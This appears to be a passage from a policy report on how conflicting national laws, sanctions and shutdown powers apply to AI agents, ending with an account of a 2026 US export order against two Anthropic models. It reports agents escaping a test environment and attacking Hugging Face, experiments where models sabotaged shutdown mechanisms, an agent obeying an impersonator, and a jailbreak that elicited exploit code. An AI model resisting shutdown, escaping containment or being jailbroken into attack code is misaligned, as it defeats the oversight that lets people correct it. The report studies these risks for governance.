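| Interests at stake | American sanctions against European data protection | American sanctions against China's control of evidence on its territory |

An American judge would probably order disclosure of the Irish logs. The CLOUD Act creates a procedure for challenging orders that conflict with foreign law, but only when the foreign country has an agreement with the United States under the Act. Germany and Ireland have none, so the provider would have to rely on comity, the general principle that courts should give weight to other countries' laws.

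However, the provider may be able to avoid the conflict by redacting the logs. Article 48 of the GDPR covers only personal data, and the prosecutors may not need the names of the manufacturer's employees or the people on its contact list. If the judge accepts redacted logs, the provider can hand over part numbers, prices and delivery offers without breaching the GDPR. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law does not apply to these logs, even though they concern a Chinese company, because they are not stored in China.

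Beijing could still use the April rules to forbid anyone from helping with the American order. A model provider with no business in China could ignore the ban fairly safely, but a manufacturer with a Shanghai office could not.

The Shanghai logs create a true conflict from the start. Redacting them would not help, because Article 36 covers all kinds of data. The manufacturer would have to ask the Chinese authorities for approval and show the American judge that it had tried. If the authorities refused, it would have to choose between Chinese and American penalties.

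Where an agent writes its logs, often a routine engineering decision, determines here whether the company can obey both countries. The company has to decide before any investigation starts, because deleting or moving logs after an order arrives could be obstruction.

### One country orders a cut-off, another expects service to continue

The EU itself caused one of the clearest cut-offs when it sanctioned the Indian refiner Nayara Energy in July 2025. It cited Rosneft's 49.13% stake in Nayara and the refiner's role in bringing in Russian oil revenue (Christakis, *When Governments Pull the Plug*, 2025). The listing barred European people and companies from making funds or "economic resources" available to Nayara, and under the Commission's guidance, services can count as such resources.

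Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email, Teams and other office software. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension and that EU law did not apply in India. The Indian government said it did not recognise unilateral sanctions. Microsoft restored the services shortly before a hearing and said it was talking to the EU about continuity of service.

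The public record contains no EU order to suspend or restore the services. Christakis thinks Microsoft probably acted out of caution, because its European subsidiaries, staff or equipment were involved in providing them. It is also unclear whether EU and Indian law truly conflicted. India's refusal to recognise the sanctions did not by itself oblige Microsoft to serve Nayara, and Microsoft restored the services before the court could decide whether anything else did.

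Suppliers often respond to sanctions by suspending service first and checking the law later. In October 2019 Adobe announced that it would shut off its software in Venezuela because of an American order, then got a licence and restored service within weeks. A customer may fail before service returns. Amsterdam Trade Bank was solvent when it went bankrupt in April 2022, after American and British sanctions on its Russian parent led other banks to block its accounts and many digital suppliers to say they could no longer support it.

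### The International Criminal Court's email

The dispute over the International Criminal Court is about who decided to cut off a user. JusticeInfo reports that the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, who was under sanctions, lost access to his Microsoft email account in 2025 and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

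British MPs questioned Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, about this on 10 February 2026. He answered that it was "the ICC's decision to terminate and respond to that sanction, not Microsoft's" (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He compared the court to Parliament, whose own digital service decides whether members can use their email.

Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later corrected this testimony and apologised to the committee, but maintained that it had never stopped serving the court. Smith's denial could be literally true if the court's staff disabled the account because of Microsoft's reported warning that the court would otherwise lose its service. But calling this the court's own decision would then be misleading. A provider can impose a cut-off by making the customer carry it out, which also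 makes it harder to tell from public records who was responsible.

The threat then spread to the whole court. In September 2026 the Dutch cloud company ProcoliX gave up its contracts with the court because it feared American sanctions, CNews reported. A defence lawyer at the court told the Russian news agency TASS that Microsoft had also ended its cooperation. Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026) relays the claim but cites no confirmation from Microsoft or the court.

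On 9 October the United States sanctioned the court as an institution. *'Piece by piece'* (Quell, 2026) reports that the measures cut the court off from American technology companies, financial services and dollars, and give American businesses six months to end their dealings with it. The EU called threats against the court's service providers unacceptable, according to The Brussels Times' *US sanctions spark new clash with EU over global justice system* (2026). But European companies do not yet face a true conflict of laws, because the EU's objection does not oblige anyone to keep serving the court.

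### Would the EU's Blocking Statute help?

The EU could create that obligation with its Blocking Statute of 1996, which forbids European people and companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex. The annex now covers certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. *Defending Justice* (2025), a brief by the Palestinian human rights group Al-Haq, proposes adding the American order that authorises sanctions over the court's work.

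In the 2021 *Bank Melli* case, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the EU's blocking statute. A Deutsche Telekom subsidiary had cancelled an Iranian bank's telephone and internet contracts after the United States reimposed sanctions. The court held that a company may end such a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying a listed American law, it must prove otherwise. National courts must also consider whether forcing the company to continue would cost it too much. This mattered to Deutsche Telekom because its group earned about half its turnover in the United States.

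The EU's blocking statute can be weak. In November 2018 SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks, suspended some Iranian banks under pressure from American sanctions, three months after the EU had added those sanctions to the statute's annex. Christakis reports that the EU only expressed regret. Al-Haq concedes that authorities have seldom applied the statute and that member states interpret it differently.

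Campaigners still want the Commission to act before the deadline for American companies to end their dealings. *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) and the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) both call for prompt activation. The letter warns that European banks, insurers and technology companies that serve the court risk secondary sanctions, which are American penalties on foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party. Timing matters because the European Parliament and the Council normally have two months to object before a change to the annex takes effect.

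The Dutch foreign minister has called the statute the "nuclear option". On 9 November the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called it a last resort, and the Commission had no date for using it, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). Their reluctance is understandable, because activating the statute would expose European companies to punishment whichever government they obeyed.

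The statute would probably have the most effect on small European providers that have little to lose in the United States, and less on a bank that needs dollars. It would bind Microsoft's subsidiaries incorporated in the EU but not their American parent company, so the same corporate group could receive opposite orders.

### Could an agent work out which law applies?

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey ways of designing AI systems to follow the law. They expect that agents will have to determine which country's law applies to an action and then apply it. An agent could consult a regularly updated database of each country's laws and follow its developer's instructions about when each applies. It could also use the user's location, information about the deployer, and contracts that name a governing law.

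Location is the easiest of these to check, but Kolt and colleagues point out that the answer also depends on the kind of action and on where the people it affects are. In the valve purchase, the employee's location shows that German and EU law apply, but it doesn't account for the American company that controls the model or the supplier's website in China. If the employee sent the same request while visiting Shanghai, it would become a data export from China, even though the buyer, supplier and order were unchanged.

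The law may also change before the agent's database is updated. China's ban on helping the JD.com investigation took effect on the day the ministry announced it. An agent that was lawfully collecting documents for a European lawyer that morning could have been doing so illegally by evening.

Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which country's law an agent follows. If developers decide, American and Chinese companies each have good reason to put their own country's law first. Kolt and colleagues want developers to disclose such choices, which would at least let a German customer see them before buying the agent.

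An agent could correctly work out that both an American court order and China's Article 36 apply to the Shanghai logs, and still have no way to obey both. Judges struggle with such cases because comity requires them to compare national interests, and a Chinese judge might compare them very differently from an American one. The manufacturer would be responsible for the agent's mistake, since AI systems are not currently legal persons with duties of their own. The agent should therefore stop and refer the decision to the manufacturer's lawyers.

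An agent would be more useful for avoiding conflicts than for resolving them. Before placing the order, it could warn that a log would create a copy in China, leave unnecessary names out of its records, or suggest an equally good supplier elsewhere. Developers could test how well agents do this. Kolt and colleagues call for evaluations of how accurately agents determine jurisdiction, and note that several existing tests cover only narrow areas such as the GDPR and the EU's AI Act.

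### What companies do in practice

Some companies build separate regional products. Watney describes how TikTok set up data centers in Ireland, Norway and Finland to satisfy European regulators, who continued to scrutinise it. Other companies plan for a cut-off. Bloomberg Law's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) describes an agreement between Microsoft and the German software company SAP, under which SAP would keep Microsoft's services running for government customers of its Delos Cloud if Washington ordered a cut-off. The agreement is untested, and Washington could threaten SAP's large American business.

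Separate products work well for an agent that operates inside one region, because the deployer can give each office its own model, tools and logs. They work less well for the purchasing agent, whose job includes buying from abroad.

Other companies withdraw, as ProcoliX did. For an agent's provider, withdrawal could mean blocking users in a country or refusing to deal with websites there. This removes the conflict but harms customers who have done nothing wrong. Customers can also leave before a provider withdraws. The International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source alternative, according to Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*. That makes the court less dependent on one American supplier, but it could still lose European suppliers who fear sanctions.

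Companies that stay tend to obey the government with the most power over them, as SWIFT did. The American model provider in the valve purchase has its headquarters and most of its assets in the United States, so it would probably hand over the Irish logs and argue with European regulators afterwards. The Federal Trade Commission added to this pressure in August 2025, when it warned American companies that weakening encryption or censoring content to satisfy a foreign government could break American consumer protection law. The warning gives companies a legal reason to resist foreign demands they might otherwise have accepted for convenience.

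Large companies can afford lawyers, duplicate systems and occasional fines. Watney argues that conflicting laws hurt smaller companies disproportionately because they cannot build duplicate systems. A small agent developer is therefore more likely to leave a market, or to rely on a large cloud provider and accept that provider's choice of which government to obey.

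## Who may order an agent stopped, and who is able to stop it?

Several companies can each stop part of a working agent, but usually none can stop all of it. Governments can order some of these stops, mostly under laws about unsafe products, illegal content or exports. The EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to have a stop function but gives no public authority the power to use it. An agent that runs an open-weight model on its user's own computer is even harder to stop, because its developer cannot switch it off.

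### Who can interrupt the purchasing agent

A model's output has no effect until the scaffolding carries it out, so ordinary measures that stop the scaffolding, such as cancelling a password or cutting a connection, work whatever the model produces, as Perez argues in *The Law of Stop* (2026). If the American provider switches off the model in Ireland, the scaffolding can still carry out a tool call it has already received. Shutting down the scaffolding, which the manufacturer can do, does not withdraw orders that have already reached the Chinese supplier.

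Perez lists six places to interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. The table lists people and companies instead, because they receive a government's orders. The speeds are rough estimates of how long the technical step takes once someone has decided on it.

| Party | What it can stop | Speed | What keeps running | Who can compel it in the valve purchase |
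|---|---|---|---|---|
| User (the employee) | The current task, if the agent has a stop button | Seconds | Tool calls already sent, and other employees' tasks | Germany |
| Deployer (the manufacturer) | The scaffolding and all its future tool calls | Seconds to minutes | Orders and messages already sent | Germany |
| Model provider | The model's replies to one customer or to everyone | Minutes | The scaffolding, which may switch to another model | The United States, and the EU for service there |
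| Cloud host (the data center's operator) | The servers it runs | Minutes, if it knows which ones matter | The scaffolding, and copies of the model elsewhere | Ireland, and the United States if the owner is American |
| Tool or website | Its own dealings with the agent | Seconds to minutes | The agent, which may pick another tool or supplier | Singapore for the translation tool, China for the supplier |
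| Payment service | Payments that have not gone through | Seconds to days, depending on the payment | The order, and the duty to pay for it | Germany if the bank is German, and the United States for many dollar payments |
| Network operator | Traffic to or from an address | Minutes | Anything that does not cross its network | The country where it operates |

The manufacturer can stop the agent most cleanly because every tool call passes through its scaffolding. If it had instead rented the whole agent from a foreign company, it could do little itself beyond cancelling the passwords it had given the agent and warning its bank.

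A website can stop an agent without knowing whose it is. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and some 700 of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. But a website that shuts an agent out protects only itself, because the agent can go elsewhere.

Deployers have even less control when agents deal with each other. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) conclude that a deployer loses "unilateral reach" once its agents share an environment with other organisations' agents. If the Chinese supplier used a sales agent, the manufacturer could stop only its own side of the negotiation.

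The agent may also interfere with the stop. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran over 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, and instructing them to allow the shutdown did not reliably prevent this. These tests were artificial, and in a separate benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. Even so, a stop should depend on something the agent cannot change, such as a password that the manufacturer can cancel.

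Other agents obey people who have no authority over them. Perez describes one that switched itself off, erased its own files and gave a stranger administrator rights because the stranger had copied the owner's display name. A company that receives an emergency order from a foreign ministry therefore has to check that the order is real, which delays stopping the agent.

### The stopping powers in the EU's AI Act

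Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The provider must build this function, and the deployer must put someone in charge of it. According to Perez, no public authority may use the function or order a company to use it.

Under Article 20, providers that have reason to think their high-risk system breaks the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 26, deployers must suspend their use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as the provider instructs presents a risk. Both articles let companies judge their own systems. Deployers are poorly placed to do so because they usually cannot inspect the model and depend on the provider for information about it.

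The duty to act can also move to a company less able to carry it out. A business that puts its own name on a high-risk agent or substantially modifies it becomes the agent's legal provider. The original developer may still run the model, but it then has to provide only information, technical access and other help, mostly for proving that the agent complies with the Act.

All these duties are among the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed to December 2027 for stand-alone systems. They will not cover the purchasing agent.

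Article 79 requires national market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale are safe and lawful, to act against risky AI systems that breach the Act. They must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the operator does not, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system that customers already use, so the power can apply to an agent already in use. But it suits a faulty product line better than an agent that finishes its task in ten minutes. Many national authorities were also slow to get ready. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was.

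Article 93 lets the Commission make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission could use Article 93 to take the purchasing agent's model off the European market, but this would cut off every other European customer too. The article does not let the Commission single out one company's agent, which the Act treats as a separate product from the model.

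The Commission has threatened to use this power. Asked about the OpenAI incident in September, a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Its first formal requests to model providers, sent on 24 August, only asked for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post; a regulator that learns of an incident this way is unlikely to stop it in time.

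### Powers outside the EU

South Korea has one of the few laws that expressly provide for an "emergency shutdown". Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate the shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the government may only recommend that companies build the function, so an agency could request a shutdown from a company that has not built one. Article 60 dates from 2020, and Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, still provides for research into how to make such a shutdown work.

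Chinese regulators can order a generative AI service suspended if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. The internet regulator can ask other authorities to block a service from abroad. The May 2026 policy on agents adds recalls in sensitive sectors. It also calls for tools that can detect and block an agent's misconduct and then recover from it, according to Geopolitechs' translation. Recovery is a useful addition because most laws don't cover what happens after a stop, but this part of the policy only promotes research.

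Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider fears of uncontrollable agents overstated, because people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and permissions or shut it down. This argument is good when applied to a purchasing agent with a fixed budget, but the OpenAI incident weakens it because those agents got around the barriers meant to isolate them. However, OpenAI had reduced some safeguards for the test.

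Russia's communications regulator can use the filtering equipment in Russian networks to block a foreign model provider without the provider's help. This would stop an agent in Moscow that relies on a model in Ireland, but would not affect the same agent running in Germany.

The United States has no AI law that lets an official order a running system stopped. The closest powers it has are export controls and sanctions, which the government can use to make an American provider withdraw its service from a person, a country or all foreigners. These powers are designed to control who receives American technology, so they are poorly suited to stopping an agent that is causing harm inside the United States.

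The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users and shut a system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The bill does not cover cloud hosts or chips.

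| Power | Who can use it | What it stops | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The deployer's staff | A high-risk system | From December 2027 for stand-alone systems |
| AI Act, Article 20 | The provider | A high-risk system that breaks the Act | From December 2027 for stand-alone systems |
| AI Act, Article 79 | National authorities | A risky system that breaks the Act | In force, but the high-risk duties come later |
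| AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | A general-purpose model's availability in the EU | In force |
| South Korea's emergency shutdown | The head of any central agency, by binding request | A system that threatens life or body | In force |
| Chinese suspension and blocking | Several regulators | A service offered to the public in China | In force |
| Chinese recalls of agents | The internet regulator and sector regulators | Agents in sensitive sectors | Policy guidance |
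| Russian network blocking | The communications regulator | Access from Russia | In force |
| American export controls and sanctions | The Commerce Department and the Treasury | An American company's service to the people the order covers | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A large developer's system | Proposed |

### Court orders and divided agencies

Courts can also order an agent stopped, but someone has to identify a defendant, bring a case and persuade a judge. American courts have acted quickly against botnets (networks of hijacked computers) once investigators had found the machines controlling them. Perez concludes that courts deal best with large harms that have already happened and are too slow for a disaster that unfolds in minutes.

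Even a successful order may not remove the capability that causes the harm. In 2024 an American court order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected for facial recognition, along with any models derived from them. The main proof of deletion was the company's own sworn statement. Outsiders cannot easily check such a statement, because anyone with access to a model can copy it quickly.

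Courts disagree about how far their orders should extend. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order for Google to remove search results worldwide, while the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal in a 2019 privacy case. A German court that wanted the purchasing agent's model switched off would have to decide whether its order should apply only in Germany or to customers everywhere.

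A website's legal right to block agents is also less clear than its technical ability to do so. LinkedIn blocked a company that was copying its users' public profiles, and an American court ordered LinkedIn to lift the block. LinkedIn won after more than five years, but on the basis of its user agreement. Perez expects disputes over blocking AI agents to start from cases like this one.

Governments often fail to settle which agency is responsible. In South Korea any central agency can request a shutdown, so each may assume that another will. Several Chinese departments enforce the rules on generative AI under five different statutes. A June 2026 American executive order assigns AI security tasks to five senior officials but does not name a leader. Perez counts four parties that can halt a high-risk system in the EU: the person overseeing it, the deployer, the provider and the market surveillance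 authority. The AI Act specifies whom they must notify but does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

A single agency would remove this confusion, but it would need working contacts with every company involved and the expertise to direct all of them. This would be hard even within one country, and no national agency could command the companies based abroad.

### Is authority or ability usually missing?

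Perez examined 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms. In about 80% of them, nothing interrupted the system. Of the 241 stops, companies made 76 themselves, for example by withdrawing a product. Government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms and cloud providers made 34. Built-in technical cut-offs accounted for the other 32.

Where a stop was possible but nobody had provided for it, the missing element was usually legal authority, but for agents it was technical in 30 of 35 such cases. This is weak evidence about purchasing agents, because 23 of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. The classification is also uncertain, because the two AI models that did the first round of coding agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible, and Perez had to resolve many of the disagreements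 with fixed rules.

### What is a "safe state" for an agent?

The AI Act requires the stop function to bring a system to a halt in a "safe state" but does not define the term. Perez found no definition in any of 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, and none of them sets out the order in which to shut down an agent's parts.

Older technologies show that how a system is stopped can matter for safety. In 2013 a locomotive caught fire on a hill above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters shut off its fuel, which stopped the engine that supplied the train's air brakes. The train later rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. When the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let aircraft already in the air complete their next planned landing.

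The damage from abruptly stopping the purchasing agent depends on when it is stopped. Suppose the manufacturer already has an order with a more expensive supplier and has told the agent to replace it.

| When the agent stops | What the manufacturer may be left with |
|---|---|
| Before it changes anything | The old order and a short delay |
| After it cancels the old order but before it places the new one | No valves, and perhaps an idle production line |
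| After it sends the new order but before it reads the confirmation | An order nobody knows about, and another 500 valves if someone restarts the agent |
| After it confirms the order but before it arranges delivery | Valves that nobody is ready to receive |

In a safe state, the manufacturer would have exactly one valid order and know which one it is. To reach that state, the scaffolding would stop issuing new tool calls, wait for replies to any already sent, save the log and only then cancel the agent's passwords. If the old order was already gone, an employee would have to finish the purchase by hand.

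This procedure is too slow for an agent that is attacking a hospital, because every further action does harm. As a partial solution, Perez proposes delaying effects that nobody can undo. A bank could briefly hold an agent's transfer, and a computer could keep deleted files recoverable. Such delays make agents less convenient, so Perez would limit them to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait.

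### Three governments try to stop the valve order

Suppose the agent has cancelled the old order and just sent the order form to China, but the website has not yet replied. Three authorities then decide to intervene. A Chinese regulator suspects the agent of collecting data illegally, the Irish Data Protection Commission objects to the use of the contact list, and the US Commerce Department suspects that the valves will end up in a weapons programme.

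**The Chinese regulator** can tell the supplier to reject the order and block the manufacturer's internet address. It is the only one of the three that can reliably prevent the sale, because the supplier is in China. It cannot stop the agent, which may order from a company in India instead. The rules on foreign AI services don't apply, because the agent is not offering content to the public in China.

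**The Irish authority** can use its GDPR powers to restrict or ban personal data processing by a company established in Ireland. In urgent cases it can go to the High Court, as it did in August 2024 over the use of X posts to train Grok. If the order succeeds, the model in Ireland stops processing the manufacturer's requests, but the supplier still has the order form. The provider's software might also redirect the requests to a data center in Virginia, which would send the contact list out of the EU and make the privacy problem worse. The Irish authority has little direct power over the manufacturer, whose lead data protection authority is German.

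The Commerce Department can order the American provider to stop serving the manufacturer wherever the model runs, so redirecting requests to another country would not get around the order. In June 2026 it issued a similar order requiring Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two models. But the manufacturer could connect its scaffolding to a French or Chinese model, and the department has no authority over the Chinese supplier.

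If all three act at once, their measures may interfere with each other. For example, the supplier rejects the order, but the model that would have read the rejection is off. Unless the scaffolding alerts the employee, the manufacturer may think valves are on the way when it has neither the old order nor the new one.

None of the three governments can shut down the scaffolding. The manufacturer could do it in minutes, and German authorities could order the company to do so if they had legal grounds. The quickest option for all three governments might therefore be to call the manufacturer, though that would also warn a company they may suspect of wrongdoing.

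### When the model runs on the user's own computer

If the manufacturer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the user, deployer and host are all in Germany, and the developer has no part in the agent's work. The Irish authority then has no data center to act on, and the Commerce Department can at most put pressure on the manufacturer's Chicago office. Neither could reach a company with no foreign offices or assets.

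If the European Commission recalled an open-weight model under Article 93, the developer could stop offering it for download but could not disable copies people already have. Those people may also have retrained or renamed their copies, which would make them harder to recognise.

Two points of control remain. The first is the local state, which can order the manufacturer to stop, inspect its premises or seize its computers. This works well against a known company but poorly against an anonymous user, whom the police must find first. If the local government is unwilling to act, a foreign government could disable the computer, but doing so may violate international law.

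The second is the network, which the agent still needs to reach suppliers, tools and banks. Network operators can block its traffic, and each of those services can refuse to deal with it. But because encryption hides which traffic is the agent's, an operator may have to disconnect the whole company. Blocking also doesn't stop an agent from deleting files on the manufacturer's own computers.

Chips could become a third point of control. Perez describes proposals for chips that work only while the chipmaker or a regulator keeps renewing their licence. Current export controls limit who may buy a chip and, in some cases, who may rent time on it, but they do not let anyone switch it off remotely. If American chipmakers adopted such a design, Washington could disable an agent on a private computer in Germany, including one that the manufacturer had moved to an open-weight model to escape an American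 cut-off. Many governments would probably refuse to buy the chips unless they had a say in who renews the licences.

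## What did the American shutdown of two AI models in June 2026 show?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours Anthropic had switched both off for every customer, including Americans. The department withdrew the order after 18 days. The episode showed that the US government could quickly cut off users anywhere from an American company's model. But no court ruled on whether the order was lawful, and agents that ran on other models kept running.

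### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both are versions of one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to some members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use such models to find and fix software flaws.

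The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get an individual licence before giving any foreign national access, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

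| Date | What happened | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases the models | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The department imposes the licence requirement | None | None |
| 26 June | The department exempts a list of organisations | None | Approved American organisations |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the requirement | The public, from 1 July | Approved American organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

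Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic committed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on how it releases future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic warned investors in its share sale prospectus that something similar could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

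### When is using a model an "export"?

The department normally controls exports through published rules and lists of technologies. It can act faster by sending an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Those letters usually concerned particular buyers, but this one covered every foreigner in the world.

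Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

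The order reached people inside the United States through the rule on *deemed exports*. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a French colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to France. Permanent residents don't count as foreigners.

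This rule suits chip designs better than AI models that people use over the internet. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought it lacked that power.

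The department could argue that access gradually gives the technology away through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. However, the deemed-export rule exempts the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though skilled programmers can work backwards from it to the original code. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some answers, such as working attack code, may themselves be controlled technology. That might justify blocking dangerous answers, but the order also covered requests to translate a letter or buy valves.

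The second legal ground is also a poor fit, because it concerns military intelligence in a few countries, while the order applied equally to a dentist in Canada. The department's legal case was probably strongest for the few foreign employees who worked directly with the weights and weakest for ordinary customers. The order was also in tension with President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

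### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, people registered with an email address and a form that did not ask their nationality. A customer's internet address suggests a location, but anyone can disguise it with a commercial virtual private network. Even accurate location data and a passport check would not have been enough to determine whom the order barred. It barred a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, but not a French colleague in the same office who had permanent residence.

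Agents make the sorting even harder, because a provider can usually see which company's account a request comes from, but not which employee gave the agent its task. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a company might break such an order if its systems automatically forwarded a foreign employee's requests to the model. In the German manufacturer's Chicago office, an American might start a purchase and a German colleague might finish it, and their requests would look much the same to the provider.

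Two weeks later, on 26 June, the department got around this problem by exempting listed organisations and their foreign employees instead of approving individuals. It could have done this from the start, which would have let Anthropic keep serving some American customers. But someone would have had to draw up the list first, and Anthropic had only about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order.

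### The disputed security risk

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a *jailbreak*, a way to get around a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government's account comes largely from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, whom Rozenshtein quotes. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. On this account, Anthropic refused, and export controls were a last resort. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter mentioned possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern.

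Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a program's code and fix its flaws, which security staff do every day. Anthropic later ran the same tests on other models, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

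Anthropic's comparison is the most specific public evidence, but it comes from the company with the most to gain from it. If the comparison is right, this jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. That does not rule out a worse jailbreak, and Anthropic expects someone to eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of attacks. Amazon's warning is also hard to dismiss as a competitor's complaint, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

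Some observers suspected a political motive for the June order, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed. In February the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. But officials were not worried only about Anthropic. At the end of June OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 models to approved customers, though it did so at the government's request and not under an order backed by criminal penalties, as Anthropic had.

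The government has published neither the Amazon report nor any tests of its own. Even the order became public only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Two days later, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other models in the same way, and whether it had followed the legally required consultation process for interim controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Spencer Fane noted in July that the detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments in the resolution were still secret, and that Lutnick had set no criteria for reimposing the controls and offered no right to a hearing or an appeal.

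### Businesses, agents and a British laboratory

The best-documented business case is Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. It sued the government on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). This looks exaggerated, because Fable 5 had been available for three days when Anthropic withdrew it, and Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. Legion's complaint that it had lost ground to competitors is more plausible.

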